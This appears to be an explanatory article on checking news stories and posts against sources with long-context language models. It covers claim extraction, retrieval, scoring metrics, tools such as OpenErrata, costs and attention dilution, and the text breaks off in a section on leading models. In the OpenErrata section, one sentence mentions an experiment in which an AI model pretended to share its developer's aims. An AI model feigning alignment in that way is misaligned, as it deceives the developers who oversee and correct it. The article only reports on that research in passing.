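# Checking News Articles and Forum Posts Against Sources with Long-Context Language Models

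## What does it mean to check a text against its sources?

Fact-checking means finding out whether the statements in a text are true. Newspapers and magazines do some of it themselves before they publish. Dedicated organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States check speeches, articles and social media posts after they appear. For more than a decade, computer scientists have tried to automate parts of the job. Most recent attempts use large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions about documents in ordinary language. The newest can process hundreds of articles at once, so an editor, forum moderator or reader can give one a news story, everything the story cites and a large amount of other reporting, and ask which statements the sources support.

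"Holding up" can mean several things, and a checker that is good at establishing one of them may be no use for another. An invented example makes them easier to keep apart. Here is a paragraph from a local news site:

> Emergency-room visits for e-scooter injuries in Marren County rose 40 percent in 2025, according to the county health department's annual injury report. "We are seeing fractures we used to see only in motorcycle crashes," said Dr. Ilse Brandt, who heads emergency medicine at St. Brendan's, the county's only hospital. On Tuesday night a charging scooter set fire to an apartment building on Quay Street and drove 60 residents out of their homes.

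And here is a post from a forum where somebody linked to the story:

> I do triage at St. Brendan's. All through 2024 I logged scooter falls as plain falls, because the system only had a scooter category for collisions. We got one for falls in January 2025, so of course the number went up.

A *claim* is a statement that could, in principle, be shown to be true or false. The news paragraph has three obvious ones: a statistic, a quotation and a report of a new event. Automatic checkers often divide text more finely, which would add claims such as that Brandt heads the department. The *evidence* is the passages that a checker compares with a claim, and the *verdict* is the checker's decision: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Some schemes use more labels. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) lists one collection of professional fact-checks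 with 27.

### Fidelity, corroboration and truth

The paragraph attributes its statistic to the health department, so the obvious first step is to open the department's report. If a table there gives 500 scooter injuries for 2024 and 700 for 2025, the rise is 40 percent and the claim passes. This checks *fidelity*, meaning whether the cited source supports the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a formal procedure for this, in which human annotators judge in two stages whether a source backs a machine-written statement. Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched a button for the same job in *Design Sketches* (2025), labelled "does the paper actually say that?"

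Fidelity is a weak requirement. Under the annotation instructions in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), a set of sentences S supports a claim if, "supposing the contents of S were true", they would give a reader greater reason to believe the claim, so even false sentences can support it.

AI models often fail even this test. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) includes an audit of the citations that three AI models attached to their answers on unsolved biomedical questions. Of the 4,649 citations that pointed to something real, and so would pass a check for dead links, 37 percent fully supported the claim beside them, 47 percent supported part of it, and 16 percent led to the wrong paper. The judges were language models that saw only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support deeper in a paper. With a second judge, the share of wrong papers was nearer 11 percent.

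The quotation needs more care because it involves two claims, that Brandt said the words and that they are true. A recording or transcript can settle whether she said them. Checking whether scooter riders arrive with motorcycle-grade fractures requires the hospital's records, since a reporter can quote her perfectly and still pass on something false. The paragraph cites no source for the fire, so there is nothing to compare that claim with.

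For the fire, a checker has to look for *corroboration*, which is support from other, independent sources. A fire department log or a rival paper's story would do, but an hour after the event there may be neither. The quotation may never have a second source if Brandt spoke to one reporter by phone. The statistic is easier to corroborate. Suppose the state's insurance regulator counts the bills that hospitals send to insurers, and its figures show scooter injuries up 38 percent. This would support the statistic because the number is nearly the same and comes from a different office with different records.

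Now go back to the forum post. If the triage worker is right, the 500 injuries in the report for 2024 were all collisions, because before January 2025 nobody at the county's only hospital could record a fall from a scooter as a scooter injury. Say that 140 scooter falls went into the 2024 books as plain falls. Then the county had 640 scooter injuries that year, and the rise to 700 is about 9 percent. So the 40 percent figure is faithful to its source, a second source corroborates it, and it is false. The regulator's count went wrong too, because the hospital bills by the same categories. (One could object that the two counts were never independent. That's correct, but neither document gives any sign of it, and a checker has only the documents.)

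*DREAM* (2026), which presents a method for grading AI-written research reports, describes an experiment that deliberately produced this failure. The experiment used 15 pairs of claims, each with one correct claim and one plausible but wrong one, and every claim had a citation that matched it. As the experimenters replaced more of the correct claims with the wrong ones, a score that compared claims only with their citations did not change, while a score that drew on outside information fell. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but that hardly matters for the unchanged score, because a measure that checks only the cited source cannot detect that the source is wrong.

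Fidelity is still a useful clue to truth. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when AI agents searched the web, the claims in their answers that were supported by the pages they found scored higher on factuality than those that weren't. A source's reputation is also a clue, but it doesn't guarantee truth either. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) distinguishes a person's credibility from a statement's factuality with the example of an honest expert who is wrong on a particular occasion because of a clouded memory.

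Guo and colleagues class claims from personal experience as uncheckable, since nobody can collect evidence on a statement like "I woke up at 7 am today". The post's claim about what one triage worker typed two years ago is nearly as hard to check. Its claim about the new category is more likely to be checkable, because a software manual or staff memo might mention it, though the hospital would have to grant access. Without such a document, the right verdict on the post is "not enough information" rather than "refuted". A checker that marked the post "refuted" would discard the only hint that the statistic is wrong.

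Guo and colleagues recommend the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence itself. The "veracity" these systems report is agreement with whatever documents they used.

### What the model stores and what it receives

A language model can draw on two kinds of material. One is *stored knowledge* (papers often write "parametric knowledge"), which the model learned in training and can recall without any document. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) measured it by giving models claims without evidence and asking for verdicts. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025 that is small by current standards, was right on 64 percent of claims from the FEVEROUS test set, where random guessing would get 50 percent. When also given the relevant evidence for each claim, it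 was right on 82 percent.

A model's stored knowledge ends at its *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain nothing. PolitiFact got poor results when it tried out ChatGPT as a fact-checker in early 2023, and DW Innovation's *GAI and LLMs in Content Verification* (2024) gives a lack of recent information as one of the causes. Cutoffs are now later. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for its current Claude models, and the page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists April 30, 2026. But if a fire was reported last Tuesday, a model relying on stored knowledge alone can still judge only whether such a fire is plausible. The absence of the fire from its training data is no evidence that the fire didn't happen.

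So the model needs documents. A user can supply them, or the checker can find them by *retrieval*, which means searching a collection or the web and passing the best matches to the model. Either way, the documents have to fit in the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as opposed to the text the model was trained on.

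Engineers measure the window in *tokens*, the units in which a model processes text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* says a token averages about three quarters of an English word, though counts vary by model and language. The current Claude models have windows of 1 million tokens and GPT-6 Astra has one of 1,050,000, so each can take in about 750,000 words. The scooter paragraph is about a hundred tokens long. A 40-page injury report with 500 words to the page would add about 27,000 tokens, and 300 local news stories of 600 words each would add another 240,000, leaving almost three quarters of the window empty.

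### Two kinds of ground truth

People who build checkers often use the term *ground truth* for whatever they treat as settled in a check. The term covers two different things.

The ground truth for checking a claim is a set of *reference sources*, documents treated as reliable enough to test the claim against. For the scooter statistic, these were the injury report and the regulator's figures. A checking system assumes that its evidence documents are factual, which is why *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states that they "must be trustworthy". The problem in Marren County came entirely from that assumption.

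The ground truth for scoring a checker is a set of *reference verdicts*, human judgements that the checker's verdicts are compared with. They usually come from professional fact-checkers, who do not always agree with one another. The labels in FEVEROUS record only whether particular evidence passages, mostly from Wikipedia, support a claim, while a PolitiFact rating judges whether a politician was right. Two checkers could both score 90 percent, one on each kind of label, and have shown quite different abilities.

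The scoring takes a little arithmetic. The figures that Bernardelle and colleagues published for Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, make a good worked example. The model received FEVEROUS claims without any evidence, half of them with the reference verdict "supported" and half with "refuted". Scaled down to 200 claims, and allowing for rounding, the results look like this:

| Reference verdict | Model's verdict: supported | Model's verdict: refuted | Total |
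|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Refuted | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| Total | 43 | 157 | 200 |

The model was right on 34 + 91 = 125 claims, an accuracy of about 0.62. *Precision* is the share of a label's uses that were correct. The model labelled 43 claims "supported" and was right on 34 of them, so its precision for that label is 34/43, or 0.79. *Recall* is the share of claims with a given correct label that the model labelled correctly. For "supported" it is 34 out of 100, or 0.34. For "refuted" the precision is 91/157 = 0.58 and the recall 0.91. Without evidence, the model rejected two thirds of the sound claims, which the accuracy figure does not show.

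F1 combines precision P and recall R for one label as 2PR/(P + R), a kind of average that is low if either of them is low. It is 0.48 for "supported" and 0.71 for "refuted". *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, here 0.59, and ranges from 0 to 1. It counts each label equally, however rare, which matters when a test set has far more of one label than another. For example, if 90 of 100 claims are false, a checker that labels every claim "refuted" has an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro F1 of 0.47, because its F1 for "supported" is zero. Including the label "not enough information" adds a row and a column to the table, and macro F1 then averages over three labels.

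### Why hand the job to a machine

Human checkers are slow, and there are few of them. In the first presidential debate of 2020, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing". To check this, a journalist has to find the job figures for two administrations, judge the sources and decide where to start counting. PolitiFact counted about 450,000 jobs added under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama and Biden if the count starts with the recovery from the recession. Guo and colleagues, who use this example, estimate that such a check takes several hours or days. They also cite studies in which fewer than half of published articles had gone through any verification.

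The fact-checking profession is not growing to meet demand. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab on June 1, 2026, spread across 116 countries, an average of fewer than four per country. In 2025, more than 30 projects stopped and 10 started. However, Forethought estimates that an AI model could work out whether a social media post needs a correcting note, and write it, for one to ten cents.

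The value of checking a text against its sources depends partly on whether long context windows make it practical. An automatic checker picks out claims, gathers evidence and returns verdicts. With a small window, it has to choose a few passages, which may be the wrong ones. With a large window, it can keep the article, the cited documents and the surrounding coverage together. Google Cloud's *Long context* recommends starting by default with everything in the window, though Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy falls as the token count grows.

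The other claim is that finding trustworthy references is the harder part. The scooter story fit easily in the context window, but a larger window would not have supplied the memo, which the hospital never published. Curated evidence can help a lot. In a test described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, macro F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the models received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, but people had already checked those claims and written up the results. No such articles exist for questions that nobody has settled yet. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that "ground truth evaluation", having some signal for what counts as a good answer, will increasingly limit truth-finding tools as they become cheaper to build.

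## How does an automatic checker work, and what does a long context window change?

Most automatic checkers are pipelines, in which each step receives only the output of the one before. The usual pipeline picks out the claims in a text, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, writes search queries, retrieves documents and ranks their passages, decides a verdict, and writes a justification. A language model can do nearly all of these steps, and some systems merge several of them. The weakness of a pipeline is that a later step cannot recover information that an earlier one dropped.

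### Turning a text into claims

OpenAI publishes a recipe for a simple checker of this kind. A model breaks a text into stand-alone claims, eight at most unless the user changes the limit. The three sentences about Marren County contain nine claims if counted finely (that St. Brendan's is the county's only hospital, that the fire was on Tuesday, and so on), so one of them would go unchecked along with the rest of the article. Splitting can also remove details needed to check a claim. The recipe's sample sentence reports a fall in unemployment in March 2024 and adds that a company announced a $10 billion merger "the same week". The split leaves the merger claim without a date, so a merger from any year would support it.

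Models find most of the claims that a text states outright. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, compared the claims that models extracted with those that human annotators had marked. GPT-5.2 found 96 percent of the annotators' claims when it received ten sentences at a time, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini found 91 percent with twenty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a smaller check, in which two people read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 machine-written answers. Only one claim misstated its answer and the model missed only three, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

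Implied claims are harder to check. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for comments in peer reviews, where a question like "Did the authors test other models?" presupposes that they didn't. Similarly, the most important claim in the triage worker's forum post is that the new category caused the rise, but the post only implies this with "so of course the number went up".

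That post is also hard to split into separate claims. On its own, "We got one for falls in January 2025" is useless as a search query, since "we" is a hospital and "one" is a category in its software. *TriQua* (2026) includes a test for this, in which a second model checks an extracted claim for words that refer to something outside it. The claim fails if the source text makes the reference clear, because the extractor should have included that information, and passes if the source is just as vague. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't catch a claim like "the number went up". The post doesn't identify the number, but the article it links to does. A checker that received only the post would pass the claim and then search the web for a number that went up. Some pipelines let the model stop at this point. For example, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*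 (2026) allows the answer "Cannot be decontextualized".

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a claim may rely on a source cited earlier. In an example from Han and colleagues, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new type of solar cell, then explains the improvement in a sentence with no citation. A checker that looks only at cited sentences would skip the explanation. Han and colleagues' checker uses a model to identify which earlier sentences a claim depends on, then tests the claim against the sources those sentences cite.

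### Finding the evidence and deciding

A good example of the search and ranking steps is the system that won FEVER 8, a 2025 contest in checking real-world claims, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025). The program cuts the document collection supplied by the organisers into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. It turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and does the same to the claim, which serves as the search query. It then picks ten of the 40 chunks closest to the claim. To keep copies of one wire story from filling the list, it favours chunks that differ from those already picked, but it gives closeness to the claim three times as much weight. Finally, it adds the text on either side of each chunk, which gives the model about 60,000 characters, or 33 pages, to read.

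Search of this kind finds documents that resemble the claim. In Marren County it would bring up the injury report and the coverage of it. A hospital memo headed "New intake codes from January" would discredit the statistic, but it shares little with "scooter injuries rose 40 percent", so it would rank low even if the hospital had put it online. A better query, such as "change in how St. Brendan's records scooter falls", might find it, but only somebody who already suspected the problem would write that query. A checker may also limit how much retrieved text it uses. OpenAI's recipe, for example, joins the retrieved passages and cuts off whatever exceeds a set number of characters.

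In *The Future of Fact Checking is Lies, I Guess*, the blogger aphyr describes what happens when a checker's search misses relevant coverage. Two articles on Factually, an AI fact-checking site, treated a story that a federal agent had shot a Chicago pastor in the head with a pepper ball at a protest as false. Fox News had reported on the video, and a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security had posted about it. The articles included a disclaimer that their findings rested on "the available materials supplied for review". If those materials lacked the coverage, the verdict should have been "not enough information".

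After retrieval, the winning FEVER 8 system checks each claim with a single call to a language model. The model writes up to ten questions that a fact-checker would need answered, answers each from a numbered source, and rates four possible verdicts from 1 to 5. The fourth verdict is for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and the system chooses whichever verdict is rated highest. The model, Qwen3-14B, is small enough to run on one graphics card and took 54 seconds per claim. The system scored 0.33, against 0.20 for the organisers' baseline. The score estimates the share of claims with both the right verdict and sound evidence, so the system failed on about two thirds of them, though it used a small 2025 model under a one-minute limit.

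A model can reach the right verdict but cite a passage that doesn't support it. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) used a separate classifier to measure how often the passage a model cited for a "supported" verdict actually implied the claim. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, got 67 percent of its verdicts right, but only 30 percent of its "supported" verdicts cited a passage that implied the claim. In an example from another dataset, the verdict was right but the cited passage gave a different date. Such errors matter a lot to an editor who has to defend a correction by pointing to the passage.

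### When splitting a claim makes things worse

Many sentences make several claims at once. Experiments from 2026 show that splitting them into separate claims often lowers the checker's accuracy, although it allows more specific results, for example that 60 residents did leave their homes but no scooter was involved.

*CREDENCE* (2026) notes that models can drop names when they split a sentence. Even a clean split can cause errors, because each piece loses the context that the others gave it. Suppose that one article reports a kitchen fire on Quay Street, another reports that a scooter battery burned down a building in a different town, and a third reports that 60 people fled a flood. Together they support every part of the Quay Street claim, even though the fire it describes never happened. Dey and Collomosse had three small open models divide claims into who, what, when, where, why and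 how, and look for evidence on each part. On claims from FEVER, which people wrote from Wikipedia, the accuracy of Gemma2-9B fell from 89 to 61 percent. When Gemma2-9B rechecked the extracted passages against the full claim, its accuracy rose to 79 percent. Across all the cases where splitting had reduced accuracy, this second check recovered about half of the loss.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, attribute the mixed results of splitting claims to how well each sub-claim is matched with its evidence. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had annotators mark the passages in news articles that settled each one. Qwen3-14B then judged each rumour as a whole. Its macro F1 was 0.56 when it received the unsplit rumour with all the evidence, and 0.63 when each sub-claim came with its own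 marked passages and the correct sub-verdict. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, still with correct sub-verdicts, the score was 0.59, a gain over 0.56 that was too small to rule out chance.

A checker in real use has no hand-marked passages or sub-verdicts known to be correct. Replacing the human sub-verdicts with the model's own, while keeping the repeated evidence, lowered macro F1 to 0.43. On a different dataset, MMM-Fact, adding sub-claims to the prompt lowered macro F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

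The type of mistake a checker makes also matters. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with a much weaker sub-claim checker, which returned "unverified" for 35 percent of sub-claims, compared with 16 percent for Qwen. With well-matched evidence, the weaker checker led to verdicts on whole rumours that were almost as good (0.58 against 0.60), apparently because an abstention misleads the final step less than a confident error does. However, it caught only 4 percent of the false sub-claims. Its results also varied a good deal from run to run, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

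Small errors on individual claims also add up. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) flags an entire answer if any claim in it fails. If a checker judges each claim correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all nine of the scooter claims correctly only 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63).

### Putting the whole text in one prompt

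A long context window lets a checker skip much of this, because the model can pick out claims, compare them with whole documents and decide in one pass. Ullrich and Drchal took a step in this direction by retrieving long passages with their surroundings, where the baseline retrieved single sentences, and they credit their win mainly to this change.

Han and colleagues compared whole documents with retrieved passages, using GPT-5-mini as the checker. With whole documents and twenty claims per call, the checker's F1 was 91.6 out of 100, at $3.46 per thousand claims. With only the retrieved passages, its F1 was 87.3, at $0.95 per thousand. The benchmark uses passages because they cost less. Sending whole documents and checking one claim at a time cost $12.84 per thousand and scored no better than the passages.

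A checker also needs the surrounding text to interpret a sentence correctly. RoastMyPost, a free tool for checking blog posts, often makes mistakes because it lacks that context. According to the Longterm Wiki, it launched in December 2025 and is led by Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. *Announcing RoastMyPost* explains that most of its checks split a post into chunks and examine each one separately. One user found that it repeatedly flagged unjustified leaps of logic in his introduction, although the justifications were in the second half of the post. Another user had quoted a fictional scenario about a company called OpenBrain, and the tool's comment wrongly said he thought the company was real. Gooen agreed that chunking caused many of the mistakes. He had already added a final step that checks the full post and deletes bad comments, but said it needed more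 work.

"Is this true?", a browser extension from April 2025, gives the model even less. The reader highlights a sentence, and the extension sends it to the search service Perplexity and shows one of four answers: "almost certainly true", "requires more context", "I don't know" or "recommended context". In *Introducing "Is this true?"*, the developer, nathanpmyoung (2025), says he wanted to offer readers context instead of a verdict, and to make checking take three clicks instead of the roughly 30 keystrokes a search takes. In one of his examples, the sentence "Rishi Sunak is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom" should bring up "recommended context" because Sunak had left office. But the sentence is correct in an article from 2023, and a model that receives only the sentence does not have the article's date.

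In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025), a veteran Wikipedia editor, describes giving ChatGPT 5 a link to Wikipedia's featured article every day for a month and asking it to find at least one error. These articles had passed a review for accuracy, but he agreed with at least one reported error in 28 of the 31. The prompt presumes that there is an error, which encourages nitpicking, and he found a few of the valid errors nitpicky, but he considered the vast majority serious. The article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave 67 floors in its introduction and 70 in the box of facts beside it, and the 70 was apparently vandalism from 2020. A checker that read the article in pieces instead of as a whole could easily have missed the contradiction.

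ChatGPT still made some mistakes when it had the whole article. It reported that a source cited for the sales of *Terraria* did not support the figure of 64 million, but the source, which was mainly about a different game, mentioned the number in passing. It also objected to the name of a legal opinion's author, which a footnote in the article already explained. Several other false reports seem to have occurred because the software that turned the web page into text garbled some of Wikipedia's templates.

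### OpenErrata

OpenErrata, a browser extension released in February 2026, is a good test of the single-prompt design because its users and developer argued about the results in public. It checks posts on LessWrong, Substack and X, and later also Wikipedia articles. The model, at first GPT-5.2, receives the full post in one agentic call, in which it can search the web repeatedly before answering. It returns a list of verdicts, each tied to a specific passage. The developer chose a single call over extracting claims first because a claim's meaning often depends on the surrounding paragraphs, and because a single call takes fewer exchanges with the model.

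The browser extension OpenErrata underlines in red only claims with concrete evidence against them, and leaves disputed claims and jokes alone, according to its Chrome store page (ZeroPath, 2026). The prompt, reasoning and sources of every investigation are public. A reader with an OpenAI key pays for the first check of a post, and everyone else who opens the post with the extension sees the stored result. The developer argued that a well-sourced check takes about five minutes, and that people who each paste the same posts into ChatGPT are duplicating work.

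Users soon found bad corrections. In one, OpenErrata flagged the phrase "earlier this month" about a paper from November 12, 2025, because it misdated the post to January 16, 2026. The post was from December 3, so the phrase was still wrong, but not for the reason given. OpenErrata's developer blamed a bug in how the extension reads dates from the page, as the user who reported the error had suspected. Another correction disputed a statement about how often an AI model had pretended to share its developer's aims in an experiment. The post's author replied that a figure just below the passage supported the statement, and guessed that OpenErrata's model couldn't see it. OpenErrata's developer thought he was right.

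A larger context window would not have helped in either case, since the missing information never reached the prompt in a usable form. OpenErrata's correction to a post about Japan is harder to excuse. It objected to a sentence on handing unwanted inherited land to the state. The next sentence was also in the prompt and, as a critic pointed out, seemed to cover the objection, because it said that the state accepts only land with some value.

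The critic's larger complaint was that a confident public correction forces an author to answer it or look evasive, and the developer had already posted one that turned out to be wrong. He also accused the developer of picking flattering examples. The developer answered that the examples were the first few corrections after the initial release, that earlier ones had been about as good, and that he had asked the author whether the posted correction was accurate, without endorsing it. A reviewer had called one of the examples a quibble before publication, and the developer kept it so that people could see what the tool produced. The critic replied that he should then have labelled it as a quibble, which seems fair. Neither gave an error rate, though the developer pointed to a public interface for sampling the corrections. Another user reported a big mistake but still thought the tool might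 be useful, then reported a "really dumb" one. Later releases moved to GPT-5.4, changed the prompt to reduce false alarms, and improved image handling.

The developer also noticed that when he deleted a stored result and ran the check again, it often found different errors that were also valid. So one run finds only some of the errors in a post, and a lack of red underlines is weak evidence that the post has no errors. Running the check several times would find more errors but cost several times as much.

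### What a check costs

Suppose the scooter article is 600 words long, or about 800 tokens. Its one cited document, the 40-page injury report, adds 27,000 tokens. Forty retrieved web pages of 1,000 words each add 53,000. The total is about 81,000 tokens, or 8 percent of a 1-million-token window.

The cost depends on the model. Song and colleagues list a price of $0.042 per million input tokens for the September 2026 version of Jev, a "decision model" that returns only the probability that a statement holds in a document. At that price, reading the 81,000 tokens once costs about a third of a cent. For models that can search, reason and write a justification, Forethought in late 2025 put the cost of 3 million tokens at a minimum of $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. If the top of the range is $100, that is between $0.33 and $33 per million tokens.

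The number of calls matters as much as the price. If the article contains 20 claims and the checker handles them one by one, the model reads the same 81,000 tokens 20 times. With *prompt caching*, the provider stores the model's processing of text that a user sends repeatedly and charges less for the repeats. The table assumes that a repeat costs a tenth of the normal price, and it includes only input costs.

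| Way of checking 20 claims | Tokens, in full-price equivalents | At $0.33 per million | At $33 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for all claims | 81,000 | $0.03 | $2.70 |
| 20 calls with caching | 234,000 | $0.08 | $7.70 |
| 20 calls without caching | 1,616,000 | $0.53 | $53 |

A model's reasoning costs extra, but turning it off can ruin the result. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a whole paper with each review comment. On reviews from computational linguistics, turning off its reasoning halved the cost, but its score for telling wrong comments from correct ones fell from 63 to 49, where 50 is guessing. In their own method, GPT-5.5 writes out what each comment asserts without reading the paper, and Jev, a cheaper model, does the reading. This method scored 63 at a quarter of the cost. Splitting claims can therefore save money when a cheap model does the reading, even if it doesn't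 improve accuracy, although 63 is not a good score for either method.

Forethought's figure of 3 million tokens is an estimate of what it would take to check everything a person reads in an hour. It assumed 30 pages with 20 sentences each, and five calls of 1,000 tokens per sentence, which gives 30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000. It called the number of calls "probably excessive". At 500 words a page, the 30 pages come to about 20,000 tokens, so this design processes 150 times as much text as the person reads. Caching would lower the cost if the calls repeat the same instructions and surrounding text. Using a single call per article would lower it much further, and the retrieved sources would then be the main expense.

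A more thorough check costs more. Gooen estimated that an in-depth review of 5,000 words by an agent running on a top model might cost $10 to $50. At that rate, checking the scooter article would cost $1.20 to $6.

Sharing results spreads the cost of checking over many readers. If an hour's reading costs $30 to check and 1,000 people read the same pages, each person's share is 3 cents. Forethought considers constant checking too expensive for most individuals, but worthwhile for texts that many people read. OpenErrata stores its results, which spreads the cost if enough of its users read the same things. In the spring of 2026 its store page showed 19 users. Few readers of a county news site would be among them, so the first person to check the scooter article would probably pay for a check that nobody else sees.

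## What goes wrong when the evidence is already in the window?

Suppose the hospital had published its memo about the new scooter category, and someone pasted it into a prompt with the injury report and 300 local news stories. The model would have the evidence it needs to doubt the 40 percent figure, but it could still get the verdict wrong, either because it overlooks the memo or because it judges from stored knowledge regardless of what the documents say.

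### How a relevant passage gets lost

A language model draws on the text in its window through *attention*. At each step, it scores each token in the window for its relevance to that step. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the information from all the tokens. A token with a weight of 0.6 supplies 60 percent of the average. The model repeats this in each of its layers, and each layer has several *attention heads* that score the tokens in different ways.

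The function that turns scores into weights, called softmax, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. To see the effect in a large window, treat each document as a single token. Say that the document that settles the claim scores d points higher than each of the N − 1 others, which all score the same. Its share of the weight is then

1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−d)).

With d = 5, the right document gets 148 times the weight of any other. Its share is 0.60 among 100 documents but falls to 0.015 among 10,000, because the 9,999 small weights together come to 67 times the large one. This effect is called *attention dilution*. To keep a share of 0.60 among 10,000 documents, d would have to rise to 9.6.

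Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in BlockSearch, a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) that they trained to find documents in its own window. BlockSearch receives up to 10,000 short passages, each with a random four-digit code, followed by a question, and returns the code of the passage that best answers it. The score, *recall@1*, is the percentage of questions for which that code is correct. The table's passages and questions come from MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine queries and web text. The smallest set of passages fills about 45,000 tokens and the largest about a million.

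| Passages in the window | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage's share of the attention output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Recall@1, BlockSearch | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Recall@1, BlockSearch with changed attention | 95.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 38.2 | 20.0 |
| Recall@1, embedding search | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |

The first row is for the layer where the model settles on its answer. The total strength of that layer's output fell by only about a third from the smallest set to the largest. With the largest set, later layers therefore still received a strong signal, but nearly all of it came from the wrong passages.

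The share also fell faster than the formula gives for a constant d. If the 0.91 is a weight, d is about 8.5, and at that d the right passage would still have a share of about a third among 10,000. Gollapudi and colleagues found that the right passage's score dropped as the set grew, so its lead shrank. With 5,000 passages, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right passage first for 33 percent of the questions, but the model named it for only 19 percent.

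They repaired much of the damage with two changes. The first multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of N. If this makes the right passage's lead equal to k times ln N, its share becomes about 1/(1 + N^(1−k)). When k is above 1, that share no longer falls as N grows. With k = 1.2, it is 0.72 among 100 passages and 0.86 among 10,000. The second change uses the model's scores, partway through its layers, to shortlist 256 passages and ignore the rest. Together, the changes raised recall@1 at a million tokens from 0.2 to 20.0 percent, about level with embedding search, the ordinary method of comparing vectors.

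Twenty percent is still low, but the test's design explains much of that. Each question has one right passage and 24 lookalikes, which are passages that an embedding model rated as close matches. The smaller sets hold all the right passages plus a random sample of the rest, so a set of 500 rarely includes any of a given question's lookalikes, while the set of 10,000 includes all 24. The test therefore gets harder as it gets longer, whatever the method. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google with no special training for this task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent. Since embedding search fell nearly as far, the lookalikes probably account for most of Gemini's drop. Fact-checkers face the same problem, because 300 news stories about one county contain many lookalikes.

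### Where in the prompt the evidence sits

The position of the evidence in the prompt also matters, at least for smaller models. Besides their tests without evidence, Bernardelle and colleagues hid the right evidence for each claim in filler text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They used prompts of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and placed the evidence at eleven positions from the beginning to the end. The table covers three of their five open models on FEVEROUS, where guessing would score 0.50. For each position, it gives the accuracy at the prompt length where the model did worst.

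| Model | No evidence | Evidence without filler | Evidence at start | Evidence in middle | Evidence at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

At its worst, Qwen2.5-7B did little better than guessing when the evidence was in the middle, and it would have done better with no evidence. Accuracy dropped even more on ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate change. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 83 percent of these claims without evidence and 84 percent with the evidence alone. When the evidence was four fifths of the way through 8,192 tokens of mostly facts about llamas, the model was right on 44 percent.

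Nelson Liu and colleagues named this dip "lost in the middle" in a 2023 paper, after finding it in question answering. It doesn't always appear. On FEVEROUS, Qwen3-32B did only slightly worse when the evidence was in the middle, and did worst when it was at the end. These are small open models from 2024 and 2025, tested with prompts far shorter than a million tokens, so they may not represent the leading models of 2026.

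### How the leading models do

For years the standard test of a long window was the "needle in a haystack", in which testers plant one odd sentence in a long text and ask the model for it. A model can do well on this and still be poor at finding evidence. MSA-4B, a model trained for very long contexts, scores almost perfectly on needle tests. On the MS MARCO test above, Gollapudi and colleagues found that its recall@1 fell from 93.8 percent with 500 passages to 16.0 percent with 10,000.

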